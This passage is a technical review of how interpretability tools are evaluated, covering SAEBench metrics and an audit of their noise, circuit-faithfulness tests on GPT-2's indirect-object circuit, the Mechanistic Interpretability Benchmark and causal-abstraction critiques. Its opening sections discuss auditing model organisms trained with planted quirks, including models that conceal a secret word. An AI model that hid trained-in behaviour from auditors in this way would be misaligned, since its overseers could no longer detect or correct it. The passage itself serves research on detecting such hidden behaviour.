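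How well an interpretability tool finds a quirk can depend as much on the model being tested as on the tool. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same three quirks into small models in seven ways and matched how often each model displayed its quirk. Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens still did much better on some versions than on others. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. SAEs gave too little valid signal for the main comparison.

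### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find because they appear in activations even when the prompt is unrelated to them, which may not be true of ordinary misbehaviour. In one common test, a model gives clues about a secret word but won't say it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most such models by applying an NLA to the difference between the activations of the trained model and the original.

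In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had trained into the model. Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an agent investigating the error renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had been causing it. An investigation like this costs $1 to $2 in fees for the agent's model and doesn't require access to activations.

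Thousands of these experiments were used to test NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the NLA texts stated a causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

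This test gives the predictor a possible cause, so it measures how well tools help to judge hypotheses rather than to come up with them. Karvonen and colleagues addressed coming up with hypotheses separately, by describing four odd behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models without the causes and asking for five guesses per attempt. For every behaviour, the cause reported in the NLA paper was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the switch into Russian, one model guessed the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

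The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Any guess is also one of several plausible ones, and the NLA may have helped Anthropic's auditors decide which to check first. But the result weakens the claim that the NLA found something investigators would otherwise have missed. Giving one audit team an NLA and another only a list of guesses, with the same budget for checking them, would test that claim directly.

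## How reliable the benchmark suites are

Auditing games are too slow for choosing between dozens of SAEs, so researchers who design SAEs mostly compare them on suites of automatic tests. The standard suite is *SAEBench*, released in full in March 2025. Its team built it because most papers on new SAE designs reported little besides reconstruction accuracy at a given L0. SAEBench takes about two hours to test each SAE, and the team used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

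### The eight metrics

| Metric | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well does the model still predict text when reconstructions replace its activations? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict a latent's activity from a short description? |
| Sparse probing | Can one latent, or a few, detect a labelled concept such as a profession? |
| Feature absorption | How often does a general latent miss cases that narrower latents have taken over? |
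| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove dangerous knowledge of biology and leave other knowledge intact? |
| RAVEL | Can changing latents edit one fact about something and leave its other facts alone? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can removing a few latents stop a classifier from relying on the wrong clue? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing the latents for one concept damage the detection of that concept only? |

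RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) uses facts about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Like Korznikov and colleagues' causal-editing test, it copies latent values from one entity to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the country but not the language. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. The overall score averages a cause score, for changing the chosen fact, and an isolation score, for leaving the others alone. The SAEBench team also tried a supervised method that learns its own directions, and its score of 0.87 is a rough guide to what is achievable. Because the mask learns from labels, a good RAVEL score means that suitable latents exist, but not that a person could find them by reading descriptions.

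SCR automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier of occupations. The test trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier learns to rely partly on gender. It then removes the latents most closely related to gender and measures accuracy on biographies with all four combinations:

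SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80, and a classifier with unbiased training data reaches 0.95, the score is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.

TPP uses one probe for each of several classes, such as dentists, architects and accountants. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and compares the damage:

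TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted probe − average drop for the other probes

If the dentist probe loses 0.20 and the others lose 0.03, the score is 0.17. SCR and TPP results both depend on how many latents the test removes, and SAEBench's main results use 20.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the case against a single score

SAEBench's main finding is that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered. But in the usual range of L0, the largest ones (65,000 latents) were best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by about 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction, such as TopK, Gated and JumpReLU, were often hard to tell apart on the other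 metrics.

The advantage was smaller or absent in small dictionaries and often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and the lead on SCR did not appear on the smaller model Pythia-160M. A design's rank also depends partly on how well it was trained. In the test version of *SAEBench* from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. By March 2025 the team had improved its training of ReLU SAEs, which then had the most absorption of any design. The team thinks the earlier result came from many latents that never activated.

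The team does not combine the eight metrics into one number, because users want different things from an SAE and the metrics have different scales and amounts of noise. Suppose SAE A scores 0.99 on loss recovered and 0.20 on SCR, and SAE B scores 0.97 and 0.30. A simple average ranks B higher, mostly because SCR scores vary more, but A is still the better choice for someone who needs accurate reconstructions. The best level of sparsity also depends on the metric. Automated interpretability scores are usually better at a low L0, TPP and RAVEL scores at an L0 above 400, and SCR scores at an L0 between 20 and 200.

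### Noise, validity and telling SAEs apart

Eight imperfect metrics are an improvement on one only if their scores mean something. There are three separate things to check:

- **Validity:** whether better SAEs get better scores.
- **Noise:** how much the score changes when the SAE stays the same.
- **Discriminative power:** how large the differences between SAEs are compared with the noise.

SAEBench requires its metrics to be reproducible, and fixing the random seed achieves that. However, fixing the seed only hides the noise, since a different seed would have given a different score.

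In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit that tested the suite for all three properties. It covers RAVEL, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. The original version uses 5 datasets, and the newer one uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled to compare SAEs with ordinary probes. The newer version is also available separately as the *SAE Probes Benchmark*. Chanin left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific flaw, and the unlearning metric because it needs a chat model.

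### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin measured noise by running each metric five times on the same public SAE, a JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, and changing only the random seed. Any variation in the scores must come from the metric.

If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For a normal distribution with a known s, 95% of differences would fall within 1.96 of these standard deviations. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the correct multiplier is larger, about 2.78:

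smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113-dataset probing, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
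| 5-dataset probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 5-dataset probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose a paper reports that a new SAE scores 0.742 on 5-dataset probing with one latent and an older one scores 0.722, each from a single run. The standard deviation is 0.009, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035. The gain of 0.02 is well below that, so it is no evidence that the new SAE is better. For TPP with 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

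Averaging over more runs lowers the threshold. With five runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 1.5s, or 0.013, which a gain of 0.02 would exceed. (The paper prints a multiplier of 1.0 here, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The threshold also depends on the SAE. On a 16,000-latent SAE from the same collection, the standard deviation for the same probing metric was 0.004 instead of 0.009, so even without the extra runs the threshold would be 0.016, and the same gain would exceed it. Researchers should measure the noise on their own SAEs and use Chanin's figures only as a rough guide.

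RAVEL's overall score varies much less than the two scores it averages. The cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02 across runs. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it was 0.001. A run that changes the chosen fact more often must therefore also disturb the other facts more, by almost the same amount. The overall score is safe to compare between SAEs, but a cause score reported alone could reflect chance differences in the mask.

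### Scores during training

Retraining the same design with another seed gives a different SAE, which adds to the problem of evaluation noise. Chanin trained two sets of SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training.

The first set contained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with an average of 50 or 100 active latents. These SAEs are very different, so a useful metric should separate them easily. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error (MSE), 5.4 to 6.6 for 113-dataset probing, 2.6 for RAVEL's overall score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. It was below 2 for TPP with 10 latents removed, so using TPP to choose the best SAE from one checkpoint would be close to choosing at random.

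TPP and SCR scores also fell as training continued. Both fell on all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even when it removed only 10. The SAEBench team had reported in 2024 that its metrics rose on average during training. Chanin treats a falling score as a clear failure of the metric, since it implies that an SAE gets worse with more training.

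That conclusion is premature, because SAEs could get worse in some respects. The SAEBench team had noticed that absorption increases with training. If narrow latents absorb parts of "female", removing ten latents will remove less of the concept, and SCR should fall. Matryoshka SAEs resist absorption, and their SCR with ten latents removed did not show the same decline. This fits the absorption explanation, although four SAEs, each trained once, are too few to establish it.

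The second set was closer to what researchers usually compare. It contained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and split the variance of 34 scores into parts due to the variant, the training seed, and fluctuation during training. The variant's share was clearly above chance for only seven scores. Four of these were basic measurements such as MSE and the fraction of latents that ever activate, two came from probing on 113 datasets, and the last was RAVEL's overall score. For the original probing metric with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

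The metrics also agreed much less on the similar Matryoshka SAEs, where the average rank correlation between them was 0.08, compared with 0.44 on the first set. For nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different with each of the three seeds. Chanin points out that a random choice among four variants would give this result about 38% of the time, so the count adds no evidence beyond the variance figures. The variants may also be about equally good, in which case they would be hard to separate even with a perfect metric. But a researcher who ran SAEBench once on these SAEs would still have found a top-scoring variant and could have published that result.

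### Correlation with known features

The remaining test concerns validity. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, where the true features are known, and built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for this artificial data. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so they could not be tested this way. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with two measures of true quality, MCC and F1. MCC compares an SAE's directions with the true ones, and F1 measures how accurately its latents detect features.

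| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |

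Sparse probing did best. It could separate bad SAEs from good ones, but it couldn't rank the good ones because their scores were too close to the maximum. When the task was to detect a single feature, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP did worst. With 10 latents removed, it had no correlation with MCC for features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. For rarer features that they presumably had no latents for, the correlation was 0.42, but it should have been about zero because these features were meant as a control. TPP had already given a strange result in SAEBench, where SAEs for a model with random parameters outscored SAEs for the trained model. SAEBench warned against reading this as a flaw, because probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with. That may be right, but TPP now has several failures that this doesn't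 explain.

The results for SCR are more mixed. When the test removed 10 latents, SCR scores correlated fairly well with true quality, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an artificial SAE with perfect latents. This may be because a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted concept in a single latent, so removing nine others can only do harm. The same effect could explain why the correlation turns negative when the test removes 50 or more latents. On altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation for 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

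Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. The evidence supports this for TPP but is less clear for SCR. SCR's worst failures occur with 50 or more latents removed, and the SAEBench team had already warned that its results break down at 500. At SAEBench's main setting of 20 latents, SCR still correlated positively with true quality, though only large differences in SCR might indicate a real difference between SAEs.

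### What the best metric misses

The 113-dataset probing metric is the most reliable in the audit, probably because it averages over so many datasets and tunes its probes more carefully. But it has a serious flaw, which is that it can't detect when latents have the wrong directions. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling a trained SAE's dictionary, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but had another latent's direction. Steering with such an SAE would fail, because the latent for French might push the model towards baseball.

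The probing score stayed at 0.881 after the shuffle, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790. Both metrics use only the encoder. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR with 10 latents removed fell from 0.208 to about zero. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour with an SAE therefore also needs a test like RAVEL. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma 2 2B's prompts, so other models have no equally steady test of the dictionary.

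A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with random weights and the usual number of active latents scored 0.745 on probing across 113 datasets and 0.694 on automated interpretability, so the trained SAE's scores of 0.881 and 0.790 are less impressive than they first appear.

### What this means for claims to the best SAE

Many claims that one SAE design beats another rely on a single training run and a small difference in score. The audit implies that such a difference is evidence of a better design only if it exceeds the metric's noise and recurs with other training seeds. Claims about reconstruction are more reliable, because MSE ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order with all three seeds. A reported reduction in error is therefore probably real, though it may not make the SAE more useful.

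A lead at several levels of sparsity is also better evidence than the threshold for a single pair suggests. SAEBench trained each design at six levels, and its package page, *SAE Bench*, strongly recommends that others compare several. If two designs were equally good and the noise were independent at each level, a particular design would lead at all six about once in 64 comparisons. The noise isn't fully independent when the SAEs share training and test data, but a lead at all six levels is still much less likely to happen by luck than a lead at one.

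Part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs still holds. Two of their five leading results came from SCR and TPP, and later work has relied on those results. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the SAEs' strength at removing spurious correlations, among other results, as a reason to build on the design. The other three leading results, on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, remain. The audit did not test the absorption metric, but the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs resist absorption doesn't depend on it alone. When Bussmann and colleagues introduced the design, they trained both Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on artificial data with a known hierarchy of features. The ordinary SAE's latents for general features switched off whenever a more specific feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on.

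It is therefore reasonable to choose a Matryoshka SAE to avoid absorption. The claim that it is the best design overall is much weaker, particularly since Korznikov and colleagues found that it recovered features worst on the same synthetic benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best.

### Responses and rival suites

SAEBench's maintainers do not appear to have published a reply to the audit. A version of their package from shortly before the audit already included probing on 113 datasets, but still included SCR and TPP. Chanin helped build SAEBench, so the audit comes partly from inside the project.

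Several researchers have proposed alternatives. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted a score that doesn't depend on the judgements of a language model. They used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of short stories. In one pair, the first story describes an immensely powerful computer and the second a device that cannot add two numbers. For each story, they average every latent's activation over the tokens, which gives two lists, v₁ and v₂. The score has three parts:

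contrast = the largest value of |v₁ − v₂| for any latent

independence = the largest value of |(v₁ + v₂) − its average over all pairs| for any latent

CE-Bench score = contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity penalty

A high contrast means at least one latent clearly separates the stories, and a high independence means at least one responds unusually strongly or weakly to their subject. The calculation always gives the same result for the same SAE. But contrast and independence each depend on a single latent per pair, so an SAE could score well even if most of its latents were useless.

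The evidence for CE-Bench's validity is its agreement with SAEBench's automated interpretability score. Across 48 SAEs, the two put 77.3% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing, and their rank correlation was 0.71. Gulko and colleagues chose the sparsity penalty's weight of 0.25 because it maximised this agreement, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55. They treat SAEBench's scores as ground truth, although automated interpretability was among the weaker metrics in the audit at telling SAEs apart, and agreement with it can't show that CE-Bench is any better. They left out Matryoshka SAEs for lack of SAEBench scores to compare with. They recommend CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, alongside other metrics.

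CE-Bench also gives higher scores to larger dictionaries, as automated interpretability does, so a researcher who relied on it alone could make absorption worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built another alternative, SynthSAEBench, because they had judged benchmarks on language models too noisy to detect improvements in SAE design.

Zhang and Wang object to how researchers choose metrics. They argue that SAEBench collects many measurements without stating what a good SAE is for, so nobody can say which metrics are necessary or what a drop in one of them means. They derive their own five requirements from a stated purpose, which makes it easier to debate whether a metric belongs in their suite. But the suite still relies on reconstruction error and a language model's predictions. A clear purpose doesn't make those measurements more accurate, so the suite would need the same kind of audit.

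## Faithfulness and the evaluation of circuits

SAE benchmarks test what latents detect and what happens when researchers change them. Researchers who propose a circuit make a larger claim, because they are explaining how parts of a network combine to produce a behaviour. They usually test this explanation by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### The indirect-object circuit

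The best-known circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, mention John again as the giver of something, and stop just before naming the recipient. The answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the model prefers it to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 attention heads, out of 144, that do most of the work in three main steps:

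1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Others use this signal to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Some heads don't fit this scheme. Two push against the correct answer, and others are backups that copy the name only when the usual name movers are missing. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%.

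Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, which they ran by ablating all other heads. Let F be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** F(C) and F(M) should stay close when the same heads are removed from both.
- **Minimality:** every head in the circuit should matter, at least once some other heads have been removed.

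The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Completeness tests whether the circuit leaves out redundant mechanisms. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit contains only one, the circuit is still faithful. But when that copy is removed from both, the circuit fails while the model still works using the other copy.

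The circuit seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But removing random heads showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse explanation.

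Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation on new sentences. If the model avoids whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the proposed algorithm but provides little evidence about which heads carry it out, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

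### How ablation choices change the score

Many later papers use a normalised version of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The measure m is often the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. As with loss recovered, the score depends on this baseline. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit has 3 and the empty circuit has 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3/4, or 0.75. If researchers instead ablate with activations from a prompt that has the opposite answer, the empty circuit might have a logit difference of −4. A circuit that still reaches 3 then scores 7/8, or 0.875, and one that gives both names equal logits scores 0.5.

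The type of ablation also determines what information remains. Suppose a head's output carries two pieces of information, that a name comes next and that the name is "Mary". Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, substitutes the head's average output over similar sentences with random names, which keeps only the first. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output from one other sentence, which keeps the first but replaces "Mary" with a specific wrong name.

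Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices. One is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, changing one or more choices at a time.

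| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Ablate at all token positions, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the mean | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Higher |

The original score was 87%, but some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had specified both edges and token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions matches their claim most closely. The median score for that method was well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

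The last row of the table involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The circuit's average of 2 is 89% of the model's average of 2.25. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Some real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average even when its logit differences are far too large on some prompts and far too small on others.

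Miller and colleagues also tested two tiny transformers, each compiled from a known program rather than trained. One calculates the share of x's in a sequence, and one of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the edge seem essential. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and found that three automatic methods, which relied on resampling, failed to recover it fully. With the resampling circuit as the reference, and with two of the methods adapted to work with edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

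Some of this sensitivity is legitimate. Researchers can use zero ablation to study how the model decides to produce a name and which one to produce, or mean ablation to study only the second decision, and report which question they chose. Sensitivity to the number of sentences used for the mean is not legitimate in this way, because nobody intends that number to change the question. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for the field to develop shared guidelines for such experiments, including tests on several distributions of prompts. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same network.

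### Statistical tests of six circuits

A percentage doesn't tell researchers how good a circuit needs to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
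- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing edges from those.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
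| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year for the end of a war | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit that handles years, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier minimality result because Wang and colleagues tested heads instead of edges and could choose which other heads to remove first.

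The failed circuits were still far from arbitrary. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges. A passing result also calls for some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a clear problem. A weak test would therefore pass bad circuits, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

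### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers need to compare methods for finding circuits, not just individual circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. The benchmark uses the same prompts and replacement activations for every method, and keeps some test data private. Its two tracks cover circuits and variables inside a computation, such as the carried 1 in addition. The tasks include identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

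In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's components by importance. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking, starting with 0.1% of the edges, and plots normalised faithfulness against size. It then calculates two scores:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.

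CPR and CMD differ when a circuit outperforms the full model. If a method leaves out the heads that oppose the correct name, faithfulness might rise to 1.4. This improves CPR but adds 0.4 to the distance CMD measures at that circuit size. CPR suits researchers who want the parts that help with a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

The leading method was a form of attribution patching. Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge, which is impractical in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

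estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here, a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement. The estimate can be poor when the effect isn't linear, so the leading version averages gradients at several points between the original input and the replacement. Its CMD was between 0.00 and 0.22 on every task and model, compared with roughly 0.7 for random circuits. Methods that learn which edges to remove were competitive but used more memory.

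Later entries improved some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, with three teams in the circuit track. A method that averages four others raised the best CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43. Another method discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. It did well on CMD in most of its results, but on multiple-choice questions in a Llama model it scored 0.45, worse than an older method's 0.09. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric and the teams submitted results for only some of the models and tasks.

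### Networks with built-in circuits

Faithfulness is still a proxy, because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2. In 2024, InterpBench created networks with circuits specified in advance. Mueller and colleagues followed its example and trained a network to implement a known circuit for identifying indirect objects. This let them use AUC to score how well each method ranks the true circuit's edges above the others.

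| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUC on the built-in circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution with averaged gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Attribution with averaged gradients, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned edge removal | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Simple attribution, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Similarity between components, without ablation | 0.42 | 0.71 |
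| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Both columns cover the indirect-object task but rank the methods quite differently. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 and worse than random on the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures each edge separately, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination. Simple attribution with mean ablation came second on the built-in circuit but was far behind on GPT-2. The CMD test uses activations from other prompts, which favours methods that do the same.

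The answer key covers only one specially trained network and one task, which isn't enough evidence to determine which column is the better guide. It does show that a method can produce highly faithful circuits in one network and fail to identify the right edges in another.

### Testing what the parts do

A faithful circuit identifies which parts of a network are important but doesn't explain what they compute. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests claims about what the parts compute. For example, if a node only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation for 8 with its activation for 14 should not change the output. The full method makes such replacements separately along every path through the network. Miller and colleagues point out that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number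 of layers.

The second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses a related test called an interchange intervention. For example, researchers might propose that a model computes 17 + 25 with an algorithm that stores a carried 1. If they replace that 1 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. They then make the corresponding replacement in the model's activations and check whether the model also outputs 32. The score is the share of these tests in which the algorithm and the model agree.

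The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the algorithm as supervision to learn directions that represent a variable. For the continent of a city in a Llama model, DAS averaged 75% across layers, compared with 68% for choosing individual activation coordinates, 64% for choosing SAE latents, and 53% for replacing the whole activation. DAS had the advantage of learning its directions for this test. The same method selected both the coordinates and the latents, so comparing those two is fairer to SAEs.

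No method found much evidence of a variable for the carried 1. The result for Gemma was no better than chance, and distributed alignment search (DAS) averaged 54% on Llama. The methods may have missed the variable, or the models may add numbers in some other way.

In the later competition, two methods with non-linear components raised the continent score from 75% to 84% and 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

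### When any network fits any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this worry is justified in principle. Interchange interventions belong to a theory called causal abstraction, which treats an algorithm as a description of a network if matching interventions have matching effects. To compare the two, researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, but the definition doesn't require this map to be linear. Under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

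The map can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. If every prompt produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the prompt, calculate the carry and store it in a separate coordinate. After an intervention, the map only has to convert the result back into an activation that makes the network give the right answer.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the indirect-object task. With flexible maps, language models with random parameters reached 100% agreement with the algorithm. Flexible maps also matched the smallest trained models they tested to the algorithm, although these models, like the random ones, could not do the task. As models trained for longer, simpler maps were enough for perfect agreement. The complexity of the map is therefore still somewhat informative, but there is no principled way to decide how much is too much.

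Researchers can avoid the proof by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This gives the restriction some support, but most researchers had searched with only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

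Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the proposed variable. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Maps that only rotate the activation avoid some of these false matches but fail on tasks that need more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm doesn't determine where the network represents each variable.

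A random control would catch the most extreme cases, where the algorithm can be mapped onto an untrained network just as easily as onto the trained one. But a parasitic feature could still pass this check, because it may depend on things the trained model has learned.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The tests can also accept too many explanations when the network is tiny and the map is simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first or only the second is true. Both give the right answer, so an explanation of the network has to show which one it uses.

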